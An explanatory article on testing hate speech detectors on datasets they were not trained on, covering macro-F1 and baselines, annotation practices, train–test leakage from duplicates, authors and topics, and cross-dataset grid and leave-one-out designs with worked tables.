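# Testing hate speech detectors on datasets they were not trained on: protocols, labels and the limits of macro-F1

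## What a hate speech detector does and how it is scored

Hate speech attacks people, or promotes hatred of them, because of their ethnicity, religion, gender, sexual orientation or another aspect of their identity. A hate speech detector is a program that gives a text a score or label indicating whether it is hateful. Platforms use detectors to delete posts or queue them for a human moderator, and social scientists use them to measure how much hate speech a platform contains. The review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) notes the limits of two simpler alternatives. Keyword filters can handle profanity but not subtler expressions of hate, and human moderation does not scale.

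Most published detectors score well on some labelled collection of posts, but many do much worse on a collection that somebody else put together. Readers can't easily judge how much that drop reveals about the detector without knowing what the score measures and how people labelled the posts.

### From text to label

Many detectors start from a pre-trained language model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which learned general patterns of English by filling in missing words. The program splits a post into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network turns these into a list of numbers that represents the whole text. A small final layer converts the list into two probabilities, "hateful" and "not hateful", which add up to one. The probability of "hateful" is the score, and the detector calls the post hateful if the score is above a chosen cut-off. The cut-off is usually 0.5,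 so the detector picks the more likely class, but a moderator who worries most about missed hate can lower it and accept more false alarms.

Fine-tuning turns a general language model into a detector. Developers supply a training dataset of labelled posts, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights until its probabilities fit the labels. The score therefore measures how closely a text resembles what one set of annotators called hateful. Older detectors also learned from labelled posts but used simpler models. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017), for example, used logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word or short phrase and turns the sum into a probability.

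A prompted language model can detect hate speech without further training. The prompt is a question about whether a text is hateful, and the program either uses the model's answer as the label or applies a cut-off to the probabilities of the possible answers. Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) used the cut-off method in *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data*.

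### Scoring 1,000 posts

In an invented test dataset of 1,000 posts, annotators labelled 100 hateful. Its prevalence, the share of texts labelled hateful, is 10%. A detector flags 150 posts, 60 of which the annotators had labelled hateful.

| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators: hateful | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Annotators: not hateful | 90 | 810 | 900 |
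| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, here 60 of 150, or 0.40. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the detector flags, here 60 of 100, or 0.60. F1 is a kind of average of the two that falls closer to the lower number. Its formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.48 here.

The same calculations apply to the non-hateful class. Of the 850 posts the detector lets pass, 810 are harmless, so precision is 0.953. It lets 810 of the 900 harmless posts pass, so recall is 0.90, and F1 is 0.926. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two classes' F1 scores, which is 0.70. Balanced accuracy, which some papers call macro recall, is the average of the two recalls, 0.60 and 0.90, which is 0.75.

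None of these numbers means much without a constant baseline, the score of a program that gives every text the same label.

| | The detector | Flags nothing | Flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of labels right) | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| F1, hateful | 0.48 | 0 | 0.18 |
| F1, not hateful | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

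On these 1,000 posts, a program that flags nothing is more accurate than the detector. This is why the field moved to macro-F1, which gives the small hateful class as much weight as the large harmless one. In *SemEval-2019 Task 5*, the report on the HatEval competition, Basile, Bosco and colleagues (2019) ranked the entries by macro-F1 because they wanted a measure independent of class size, though macro-F1 is only partly independent of it. The program that flags nothing still scores a macro-F1 of 0.47 on these posts, so that score should be read as the floor rather than as half marks.

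The invented detector is not unusually bad. Davidson and colleagues' best model had a precision of 0.44 and a recall of 0.61 on the hate class, but they reported an overall F1 of 0.90. That figure cannot be a macro-F1, because the model's F1 on hate was about 0.51, and the plain average over their three classes could not exceed 0.84 even if the other two were perfect. The overall figure must give more weight to the large classes, and 76% of the tweets are labelled "offensive". In *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019) gave the scores for each class, which is much more useful. Their simplest model had an F1 of 0.86 on harmless tweets and 0.52 on offensive ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.69, and it found only 43% of the offensive tweets. Labelling every tweet harmless would have given a macro-F1 of 0.42.

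Unlike precision, recall and scores such as F1, average precision does not depend on a chosen cut-off. Computing it means sorting the posts from highest score to lowest, finding at each hateful post the share of posts so far that are hateful, and averaging those shares. If a list of ten posts has its three hateful ones in places 1, 3 and 6, the shares are 1, 0.67 and 0.50, and average precision is 0.72. This is the area under the curve of precision against recall over all cut-offs. A detector that ranks a large dataset at random scores about the prevalence, so 0.72 is excellent if 10% of posts are hateful but no better than chance if 72% are.

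### Where the labels come from

All these measures assume that the annotators' labels are correct. A random sample of posts contains little hate speech, so researchers most commonly find posts to label by searching for keywords. Davidson and colleagues took words and phrases from Hatebase, a public lexicon of hate terms, and found Twitter users who had posted them. They collected 85.4 million tweets from those users' timelines and drew about 25,000 that contained a term from the lexicon. Even so, the annotators judged only 5% of these to be hate speech. Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, searched for slurs and for terms that tend to attract abuse, including the hashtag of an Australian cooking show whose female contestants drew sexist comments.

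Another way is to sample a community. ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Hatred*, gathered 4.7 million tweets from the most-followed accounts of American hate groups. They wanted implicit hate, which people convey by stereotype, irony, insinuation or code, rather than explicit hate, which people state openly and often with slurs. So they removed tweets that an existing classifier marked as offensive or that contained listed swear words or slurs. By their count, 3.2% of the hateful tweets in the resulting Implicit Hate Corpus contain an expletive, compared with 69.8% in the data of Davidson and colleagues.

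Annotators work from written guidelines. Waseem and Hovy drew up eleven criteria, such as using a slur or negatively stereotyping a minority, labeled the posts themselves and had an outside annotator review the labels. Davidson and colleagues gave crowd workers a definition and told them that an offensive word did not by itself make a tweet hateful. Usually three or more people label each post and the majority label is used. For HatEval, which concerns hate against immigrants and women, the crowd workers' combined label counted as one vote alongside the votes of two experts.

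The majority vote hides a lot of disagreement. All three annotators agreed on just 45.6% of the tweets in the Implicit Hate Corpus. In the dataset of Davidson and colleagues, a majority of annotators labelled 5% of the tweets hateful, but the label was unanimous for only 1.3%. In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) sorted posts from Twitter and from Gab, another social network, into hateful, offensive and normal, and left out 919 posts on which the three annotators chose three different labels. When one annotator was outvoted, a detector that is marked wrong may have given the same label as that annotator.

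Two datasets were built differently. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) created the dataset known as DynaHate by having twenty trained annotators write entries over four rounds to trick a detector, which the team retrained between rounds. From the second round on, half the entries are small edits of other entries, made to flip the label. In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) replaced the vote with a continuous score. Their annotators rated each comment on ten questions, including ones about insult, dehumanisation and violence, and a statistical model combined the answers into the score while correcting for how severe each annotator tended to be. Because the score is continuous, their dataset, Measuring Hate Speech, has no fixed hateful share, and anyone who needs a yes-or-no label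 has to make one. *PEACE* (2023) cuts the score at 0.5, while *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) instead uses the one question that asks directly whether a comment is hate speech.

A label mapping is a rule that turns a dataset's own categories into "hateful" and "not hateful", and the choice of mapping can greatly change the share of examples labelled hateful. If only the hate class counts, about 5% of the tweets in Davidson and colleagues' dataset are hateful. Dang and colleagues also count the offensive tweets, which raises the share to 83%. Definitions of hate also differ between datasets, and a mapping cannot correct for that. In the table below, the shares for Waseem and Hovy, for HateXplain's hateful class and for the group-directed tweets in OLID, the dataset of Zampieri and colleagues, were calculated by dividing the printed counts.

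| Dataset | Source | Size | Labels | Share labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Twitter, keyword search | 16,914 | Racist, sexist, neither | 32% |
| Davidson and colleagues | Twitter, keyword search | 24,802 | Hate, offensive, neither | 5% (83% with offensive) |
| HatEval | Twitter, keywords and selected accounts | 19,600, of which 13,000 English | Hateful or not | 42% (English) |
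| OLID | Twitter, keyword search | 14,100 | Offensive or not; aimed at an individual, a group or other | 33% offensive; 8% offensive and aimed at a group |
| HateXplain | Twitter and Gab, keyword search | 20,148 | Hateful, offensive, normal | 31% of posts with a majority label (59% with offensive) |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Twitter, hate-group accounts | 22,584 | Explicit hate, implicit hate, not hate | 40% |
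| DynaHate | Written by annotators | 41,255 | Hate or not, with type and targeted group | 54% |
| Measuring Hate Speech | YouTube, Twitter, Reddit | 50,070 | Ten ratings, one continuous score | None fixed |

The public release of Measuring Hate Speech is smaller, at 39,565 comments according to Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech*.

The figures in the last column depend far more on the dataset builders' choices than on how common hateful or offensive posts are online. Zampieri and colleagues tried different search terms until roughly 30% of their tweets were offensive. Basile and colleagues found that about 10% of the tweets they annotated were hateful, then released a dataset with a higher share of hateful tweets.

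### A random split and a held-out dataset

In the standard test, researchers shuffle one dataset and set part of it aside. ElSherief and colleagues trained on 60% of their tweets, tuned on 20% and tested on the remaining 20%. The detector was not trained on the test posts, but they share the training posts' platform, years, collection method, annotators and guidelines. A good score means that the detector can reproduce those annotators' decisions on more posts of the same kind. Treating the score as a forecast for new posts assumes, as Yin and Zubiaga point out, that training, test and future posts all come from the same distribution.

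A cross-dataset test drops that assumption. Researchers train the detector on one or more datasets and score it on a different one, without further training on it, as in *xList-Hate* (2026). The cooking-show hashtag is the third most frequent word in Waseem and Hovy's sexist tweets, so a detector that relies on it does well on a random split of their data but gains nothing from it on posts from Gab. But the new dataset also reflects a second team's idea of hate, so a low score can come from that difference or from the detector's reliance on cues like the hashtag. Two variants recur in the literature. In leave-one-dataset-out, researchers train on all their datasets but one, score on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset. In leave-one-style-out, they remove one style of hate, such as implicit hate, from training and score on that style.

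Concern about how detectors perform on datasets they were not trained on goes back to a 2018 paper, *All You Need is "Love"*. In it, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues trained four detector architectures, from logistic regression on character strings to neural networks, on each of four datasets. Within each dataset, the architectures' macro-F1 scores differed by at most 0.07. On Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks, for example, all four scored between 0.85 and 0.87. When they tested trained detectors on the other datasets, macro-F1 fell to between 0.11 and 0.51. They concluded that architecture mattered less than the type of data and the labelling criteria.

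The conclusion has held up better than the numbers. The score of 0.11 came from a network trained on the tweets of Davidson and colleagues and tested on the Wikipedia comments. By Gröndahl and colleagues' class counts, labelling every comment an attack would score about 0.105, so this network must have flagged the great majority of the harmless comments. That is a real failure, though a different cut-off might have corrected some of it. The detectors also predate BERT. In the later experiments that Yin and Zubiaga review, BERT models lost between 2 and 30 points of macro-F1 when tested on another dataset. A 2-point loss is negligible, and Yin and Zubiaga attribute such differences between pairs of datasets to search terms, topics, platforms and label definitions.

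## Why scores within one dataset come out too high

A random split puts similar posts in both the training and test sets, and in hate speech datasets the similarity often has little to do with hate. The test set may contain copies of training posts, more posts by the same few people, or more posts about the same television show. A detector can use any of these to get the label right. Researchers measured most of these effects in 2019 and 2020, and much of the evidence comes from a single dataset, Waseem and Hovy's collection of tweets.

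### Leaked answers

In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) reran the two detectors with the best published results on those tweets. Using the original code, they reproduced the published scores almost exactly, with macro-F1 scores of 0.931 and 0.945 over three classes (racist, sexist and neither). They also found that both programs leaked information about the test tweets into training.

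The first detector, by Badjatiya and colleagues, worked in two stages. A neural network learned to classify the tweets, and in doing so learned a list of numbers for each word. The program then averaged the lists for all the words in a tweet and passed the average to a set of decision trees, which chose the label. Badjatiya and colleagues split the data into training and test parts only for the second stage, so the network had already learned from the test tweets and their labels. If a rare word occurred only in one sexist test tweet, training had pushed that word's numbers towards "sexist". When Arango and colleagues trained the network on the training part alone, macro-F1 dropped from 0.931 to 0.731 and recall on sexist tweets from 88% to 48%.

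The second detector, by Agrawal and Awekar, scored too high because of a mistake in oversampling, which means copying posts from a rare class so that the algorithm trains on them more often. Copying posts within the training data is fine, but Agrawal and Awekar put three copies of each hateful tweet into the dataset before splitting it, so copies of the same tweet landed in both the training and test parts. Arango and colleagues calculate that with 15% of the data in the test part, 38% of hateful tweets have copies in both parts, and that a program that only looks for repeats would reach an average F1 of 0.66.

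That understates the leak. A copy in the test part has no duplicate in the training part only if both other copies also landed in the test part, and the chance of that is 0.15 × 0.15, or about 2%. A program that memorised the training tweets would therefore recognise about 98% of the hateful test tweets and score close to 0.99, without having learned what makes a tweet hateful.

When Arango and colleagues split the data before copying the hateful tweets, rather than after, macro-F1 fell from 0.945 to 0.796. The detector could no longer benefit from memorising tweets that also appeared in the test set, but that may not explain the whole drop. Based on their class counts, tripling the hateful tweets before the split also raises the hateful share of the test set from 32% to about 59%, which makes high precision on the hateful classes easier to reach.

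### Near-duplicates

Copies also get into datasets without a programming mistake. People repost, spammers fill in templates, and a merged dataset can contain the same post twice. Exact copies are easy to find by comparing the texts after removing links, user names and differences in capitals. Near-duplicates take more work to find, and there are two common methods.

One check for overlap between training and test posts is to count the 5-grams (runs of five consecutive units of text, such as words) that two posts share. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) shows how much this check can miss. Its data were posts about mental health and artificial variants of many of them. After a random split, 13,164 of the 26,228 test records, about half, were related to a training record: either a variant of a training post or an original whose variants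 were in training. The 5-gram check caught the nearly verbatim matches but missed the paraphrases. Keeping every original and its variants in the same part of the split, and testing only on originals, solved the problem. The 5-gram check then flagged only 83 of 22,380 test posts, which turned out to be reposts and templated texts.

The other way to find near-duplicates is to have a language model turn each post into a list of numbers, then compute the cosine similarity of two lists. The result is close to 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in nearly the same direction. *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) describes this check for a competition in which programs rewrote social media posts as plain claims. So many test posts had a near-duplicate among the posts released earlier that finding the closest one and reusing its answer was often good enough.

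This method can catch paraphrases, but someone has to choose a similarity cut-off and read the pairs near it. In hate speech data, two nearly identical posts can also correctly have opposite labels. DynaHate contains such pairs, made by editing a post so that its label flips, and deleting near-duplicates would remove what makes the dataset useful. It is better to keep both posts and put them in the same part of the split.

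Near-duplicates can also have opposite labels because the annotators were inconsistent. *On Analyzing Annotation Consistency in Online Abusive Behavior Datasets* (2020) finds such inconsistencies by comparing contentious tweets with their closest matches in Founta and colleagues' dataset of about 100,000 tweets. A list of near-duplicates is therefore useful even to a team that isn't worried about leakage.

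### A dataset with two main authors

Even with the leaks corrected, both detectors still used a random split of Waseem and Hovy's tweets, and two users wrote 65% of the hateful ones. According to Arango and colleagues, one user wrote 44% of the sexist tweets and another wrote 96% of the racist ones. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that a single account wrote 99% of the racist tweets and two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones.

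Waseem and Hovy released tweet IDs instead of texts, so each team can download only the tweets still on Twitter. This is probably why Arango and colleagues recovered 14,949 tweets in late 2018, while *You Are What You Tweet* (2020) reports about 10,000, of which only six were racist. Papers that report scores on "the Waseem and Hovy dataset" may therefore have used quite different collections.

With so few authors, a detector can score well by learning their favourite phrases and subjects. Arango and colleagues considered a hypothetical rule that labels every tweet by one of the two users as sexist, every tweet by the other as racist, and all remaining tweets as harmless. They put its macro-F1 at 0.87, though the shares they print give about 0.84. Either figure is higher than the scores of both corrected detectors, even though the rule only checks who wrote each tweet.

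They then divided the tweets in three different ways, each time with no author in both parts, and averaged the results. The detectors scored 0.439 and 0.349. These scores are for two classes (hateful or not), so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier 0.731 and 0.796. A better comparison is with the constant baseline, a program that flags nothing, which would average about 0.32 given the class counts for the three divisions. The second detector scored barely above that and found 3.5% of the hateful tweets, while the first found 15%.

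The test was harsh because, in one of the three divisions, nearly all the hateful training tweets came from three accounts, which left the detector hardly any other examples to learn from. The low scores show that a detector trained on this dataset learns very little about hate written by anyone but the dataset's main authors. They don't measure how many points of a random-split score come from recognising authors, because splitting by author also made the training data less varied.

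Arango and colleagues also tried to repair the dataset by keeping at most 250 tweets per user and class and adding 1,430 hateful tweets from Davidson and colleagues. With no author in both parts, the detectors now scored 0.784 and 0.758, and they also transferred better to the HatEval tweets. But the repair may have created a new shortcut. The added tweets were all hateful and made up 49% of the hateful class, so a detector could improve its score a lot by learning to recognize Davidson and colleagues' tweets.

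In *Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off*, Meisenbacher, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a detector's internal representation of a tweet reveals who wrote it. They fine-tuned BERT on Waseem and Hovy's tweets, then trained a logistic regression to predict the author from the vector BERT uses to classify each tweet as hateful or not. Among the ten most prolific authors, it correctly identified the author of 88.2% of test tweets, compared with 53.1% for always guessing the most frequent author.

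Most of that information was present before the detector was trained on hate speech, since BERT without fine-tuning gave 84.0%. On Reddit comments by 25 authors, fine-tuning slightly lowered the figure, from 40.7% to 39.8%. So the experiment shows that information about authorship is available to a detector, while the author split is better evidence that detectors rely on it.

### Topics that give the label away

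Wiegand and colleagues trained one simple classifier, FastText, on each of six datasets of abusive language. They estimated how much of the abuse in each dataset was explicit by checking it against a list of abusive words. Scores were mostly lower on datasets with less explicit abuse, as one would expect, since implicit abuse contains fewer words that signal it. Waseem and Hovy's tweets were the exception. Only 44% of the abusive tweets contained a listed word, but macro-F1 was 0.805, well above the 0.718 for a dataset where the share was 51%.

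Wiegand and colleagues found the explanation in the datasets' vocabulary. They ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word occurs with a label than it would by chance. In Founta and colleagues' tweets, which are closer to a random sample, the top ten words were swear words, slurs and insults. The top ten in Waseem and Hovy's tweets included "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport", because the dataset contains many sexist tweets about women who commentate on football and few harmless tweets about the game.

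The researchers ran the classifier on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, but when the researchers read the tweets, they found that at most 5% were abusive. A random split can't reveal this problem because the test part has the same shortage of harmless football tweets as the training part.

Removing 25 such topic words lowered macro-F1 from 0.805 to 0.747. Removing the 17 terms that Waseem and Hovy had searched for lowered it to 0.763. The first result better measures how much the classifier relies on topic, because some of the search terms are slurs, which are legitimate evidence of hate speech. Wiegand and colleagues note that they looked for topic words only among the 100 most predictive words, so the full effect is probably larger. When they tested the classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets on the other five datasets, it scored between 0.53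 and 0.62.

Collecting posts by topic does not always inflate scores. In *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Razo and Kübler (2020) noted that Wiegand and colleagues had compared datasets from different platforms, and instead drew general and topic-based samples from the same data. On Wikipedia comments, F1 on the abusive class was 0.66 for the general sample and 0.52 for the sample selected with topic words such as "immigration" and "feminism". On news-site comments, it was 0.34 and 0.29. Selecting by topic made the task harder in both cases, presumably because abusive and harmless comments were now about the same subjects. The kind of inflation seen in Waseem and Hovy's data occurs only when a topic is associated with one label, as football is there.

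Harmless posts can also be recognisable by their topic. In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) studied about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, a tenth of them labelled toxic. They sorted the comments into 20 topics using a topic model, an algorithm that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. From each topic's most typical words, they judged that eleven concerned the running of Wikipedia: editing, sources, copyright and page layout. These eleven topics made up 54% of all comments but only 18% of the toxic ones.

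They then fine-tuned BERT with and without those comments and tested both versions on tweets from the Waseem and Hovy dataset and the Founta et al. dataset. The first five rows below give the share of each class that the detector labelled correctly.

| | Trained on all comments | Without the harmless Wikipedia-specific ones | Without any Wikipedia-specific ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive tweets | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
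| Hateful tweets | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Sexist tweets | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Racist tweets | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Harmless tweets | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Macro-F1 on Wikipedia test comments | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The gains on tweets are small, and detection of racist tweets got worse in the last column. But the detector improved on abusive and harmless tweets at once. A change in class balance alone can't explain that, because when Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko varied only the ratio of toxic to harmless comments, performance improved on one class and fell on the other. Most strikingly, the last row shows that more than half of the dataset made no difference to the score on Wikipedia itself. In a further experiment, they trained only on the Wikipedia-specific comments, and the detector wrongly flagged far more harmless tweets because it had learned to associate harmless text with editing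 an encyclopedia.

### Which split removes which problem

The general remedy is to decide what the training and test sets must not share, group the posts that share it, and assign each whole group to one set or the other.

| What the parts share | How to find it | What removes it | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies and paraphrases | Exact matching, shared 5-grams, cosine similarity | Keep related posts together; copy or reword posts only after the split | Authors and topics |
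| Authors | Count posts per author and label | Put each author in one part only; cap the posts per author | Topics that many authors share |
| Topics and search terms | List the words most tied to each label; run a topic model | Put each topic in one part only; add harmless posts on the same topic | Authors who write about several topics |
| Events and campaigns | Plot the labels by date | Train on earlier posts and test on later ones | Authors who are active throughout |

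An author split is simple if the authors are known. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) describes one for 286,994 Reddit posts. The procedure groups the posts by user, assigns each user to the training, validation or test part, then checks that no user appears in more than one part. The split probably mattered less there than it would for Waseem and Hovy's tweets, because the anxiety posts came from 86,880 people, most of whom wrote only one or two.

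Hate speech datasets often don't identify who wrote each post. Davidson and colleagues published only texts and labels, but gave Arango and colleagues the author information privately. The HatEval organisers declined to share theirs, citing European privacy law and arguing that detection should be about language, not users. That is a reasonable view of what a detector should use, but without author information nobody outside the team can check whether a detector uses authorship anyway. Replacing user names with anonymous codes would allow the check, although it carries some privacy risk.

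Splitting by time comes closest to how a platform uses a detector, which is trained on old posts and applied to new ones. It keeps a burst of tweets about one episode of a cooking show from appearing in both the training and test sets. A prolific author who keeps posting can still appear in both, so a time split works best together with an author split.

### What recent papers do

Researchers now seem to know about leaks from oversampling. Nge, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation*, state that they oversampled and reworded training posts only. *Feature Selection Empowered BERT for Detection of Hate Speech with Vocabulary Augmentation* (2025) likewise filters the training part and keeps the test part fixed. Both papers still split their data at random. In Nge and colleagues' tests on sentences from a white supremacist forum,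 adding reworded posts raised the accuracy of a simple word-weighting model from 89.7% to 98.2%. The best large model reached 93.2% without reworded posts. The simple model's gain may be real, but leaked paraphrases would also produce a jump of that size, so the result deserves a near-duplicate check.

The author problem has had less attention. In *Efficient Hate Speech Detection*, Abusaqer, Saquer and Shatnawi (2025) compared 38 models with five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test part, but they do not describe separating authors between the training and test parts. They report an F1 of 0.897 and an accuracy of 0.859 for their best model on Waseem and Hovy's tweets. Given the class sizes, those two figures are consistent only if the F1 is for the non-hateful class. F1 on the hateful class is then about 0.78 and macro-F1 about 0.84. A program that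 flagged everything by the two main authors would score about 0.86 on the same two classes, assuming those two posted nothing harmless.

Pooling datasets adds another shortcut, because a program can guess a post's label from the dataset it came from. Abusaqer and colleagues merged Waseem and Hovy's tweets with those of Davidson and colleagues and a smaller set of comments. They counted offensive tweets as hateful, so 83% of the tweets from Davidson and colleagues are labelled hateful, compared with about 30% of the other posts. A program that only recognised which dataset a post came from would be right 76% of the time, compared with 58% for always choosing the larger class.

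They also found that RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 0.919 on a large balanced collection of raw posts and 0.865 on a cleaned one, and concluded that cleaning removes useful signals. But the cleaning also removed duplicates, and the raw collection draws on many overlapping kinds of source. Copies of the same post in both the training and test data could explain some or all of the difference. Removing the duplicates from the raw posts and testing again would show how much.

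More papers now add a test on newly collected posts. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Tisha, Tabassum and colleagues (2026) report that a detector for Bangla had an F1 of 0.914 on standard datasets and 0.753 on about 200 new posts. Some of that gap may exist because the first score is inflated, since they trained on merged datasets and don't mention removing duplicates in their cleaning steps. But they also chose the new posts to be hard, with sarcasm and emojis, and nearly half of the hateful ones are implicit, so the two scores alone can't show how much of the gap comes from inflation.

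## How tests across datasets are designed

A single score on one set of new posts, like Tisha and colleagues' Bangla result, doesn't show whether the detector is weak or the dataset is hard. Testing several detectors on several datasets helps distinguish the two, and researchers usually do this in one of three ways.

### Three designs

For a full grid, researchers split every dataset into a training part and a test part, train one detector on each training part, and score every detector on every test part. Five datasets take five training runs and give 25 scores. The five scores on the diagonal come from testing each detector on posts from its own dataset, and the other 20 come from cross-dataset tests. Researchers use the grid to learn which dataset is worth training on and which datasets are similar enough that a detector trained on one works on another.

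Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains a detector on the pooled training parts of all the datasets but one, then tests it on the one left out. With five datasets, this takes five training runs and gives five scores. The scores estimate how well a detector trained on everything available will do on the next dataset somebody builds. The estimate holds only if that dataset differs from the existing ones about as much as they differ from each other.

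In the last design, pooled training with a new test dataset, the team trains one detector on all the data it has, then collects and labels fresh posts to test it on. This comes closest to how a platform would use the detector, and if the team labels the posts last, the labels can't have influenced any earlier decision. But the result is one score on one dataset, which may be unusually easy or hard.

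### A grid of three datasets

The macro-F1 scores below are invented. The second-to-last column is each detector's average score on the two datasets it was not trained on, and the last column is its diagonal score minus that average.

| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C | Average on the other two | Fall from the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
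| B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Average of the other two detectors | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.75 | | |

The row averages measure how good each dataset is for training, and A is the best. The column averages measure how easy each dataset is as a test set. C is the easiest, perhaps because its hate is mostly explicit, or just because of its class mix.

Papers often measure generalisation by the fall from the diagonal, but this can rank detectors wrongly. The detector trained on A loses 22 points and the one trained on B only 4, yet A's detector does better on other teams' posts. B's fall is small because B is a hard dataset, on which even its own detector reaches only 0.70. The fall also depends on leaks. If removing duplicates from A's test part lowered the 0.92 to 0.82, A's fall would shrink to 12 points, although the detector would be no better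 on other datasets.

Row averages are hard to compare because each row leaves out a different column. B's average includes the easy dataset C, which C's average leaves out. On A, the only dataset that neither detector was trained on, the detector trained on C scores 0.64 and the one trained on B scores 0.60, the reverse of their order in the row averages. It is safer to compare two training datasets only on test datasets that neither detector was trained on.

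### Four Twitter datasets

In *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019) trained BERT on each of four Twitter datasets and tested each resulting model on all four. They studied abuse in general, so their positive class includes offensive tweets as well as hateful ones. The scores are from their paper, and the averages and drops in score are calculated from them here.

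| Trained on | Waseem and Hovy | Davidson | Founta | OLID | Average on the other three | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 0.876 | 0.530 | 0.582 | 0.598 | 0.570 | 0.305 |
| Davidson | 0.693 | 0.935 | 0.916 | 0.685 | 0.764 | 0.171 |
| Founta | 0.605 | 0.756 | 0.934 | 0.745 | 0.702 | 0.232 |
| OLID | 0.627 | 0.731 | 0.916 | 0.774 | 0.758 | 0.016 |
| Average of the other three detectors | 0.642 | 0.672 | 0.805 | 0.676 | | |

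OLID corresponds to B. The detector trained on it loses less than two points on average when tested on other datasets, and it scores far higher on Founta and colleagues' tweets than on OLID itself. But it scores no higher on other datasets than the detector trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets, which loses 17 points.

The row averages are misleading here too. OLID has a higher average as a training dataset than Founta and colleagues' (0.758 against 0.702), but the Founta row leaves out the easiest column. On the two test datasets that are new to both detectors, they average 0.679 and 0.680. Training on Founta's roughly 80,000 tweets therefore brought no real improvement there over training on OLID's roughly 11,000.

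Swamy and colleagues concluded that datasets with a larger share of abusive posts generalise better. Davidson and colleagues' dataset is the only one of the four where most tweets are abusive, and it has the best row average. But when detectors are compared in pairs on datasets neither was trained on, the detector trained on it leads the one trained on OLID by only about 3 points and the one trained on Founta and colleagues' dataset by about 1. The datasets also differ in their search terms, annotators and guidelines, so a small lead for one dataset is weak evidence for the conclusion. Swamy and colleagues also point to a similar pattern in *Cross-Domain Detection of Abusive Language Online*, a 2018 study by Karan and Šnajder that tested nine datasets.

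*How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models generalize across datasets?* (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, 2021) reports a larger experiment on what makes a detector work on other datasets. The researchers used nine English datasets and 1,698 classifiers of four types: BERT, its smaller variant ALBERT, fastText and support vector machines, an older method that separates two classes by the widest possible gap. They then trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict each classifier's performance from features of the model and the data.

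Detectors performed well on other datasets only if they also performed well within the training dataset. Their performance on other datasets also depended on the categories in the training and test datasets and on the share of words in the test dataset that were missing from the training dataset. "Toxic", "abusive" and "offensive" worked better as training categories than "hate speech", perhaps because they are broader.

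A detector can score low on the dataset it was trained on because it has learned little or because the dataset is hard, and only having learned little should lower its scores on other datasets. OLID, which has the lowest diagonal score in the Swamy grid but the second-highest row average, may therefore not be a real exception to the precondition.

### Leaving out one dataset of nine

Yuan and Rizoiu (2022), in *Detect Hate Speech in Unseen Domains using Multi-Task Learning*, combined a grid of train–test pairs with leave-one-dataset-out testing. They describe the grid as having 81 pairs and print the 72 that train and test on different datasets. Eight of their nine datasets came from earlier work, and they built the ninth, PubFigs-L, from tweets by 15 American public figures.

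The pooled detector shared one BERT model across all the training datasets and had a separate set of output layers for each. Each set of layers learned its own dataset's categories, so a dataset with two labels and one with four could train the same BERT model. The researchers then froze BERT and trained one new output, harmful or harmless, on all the pooled posts. The table compares the pooled detector's macro-F1 on each left-out dataset with the scores of the eight detectors trained on one dataset each. The averages are calculated from the printed scores.

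| Left-out dataset | Pool of the other eight | Average single-dataset detector | Best single-dataset detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 0.682 | 0.529 | 0.635 (PubFigs-L) |
| Waseem and Hovy | 0.380 | 0.519 | 0.605 (PubFigs-L) |
| Reddit | 0.846 | 0.576 | 0.838 (Gab) |
| Gab | 0.874 | 0.617 | 0.808 (Reddit) |
| Fox News comments | 0.615 | 0.520 | 0.574 (Stormfront) |
| Stormfront forum | 0.683 | 0.491 | 0.565 (Gab) |
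| HASOC 2019 (English) | 0.531 | 0.507 | 0.596 (PubFigs-L) |
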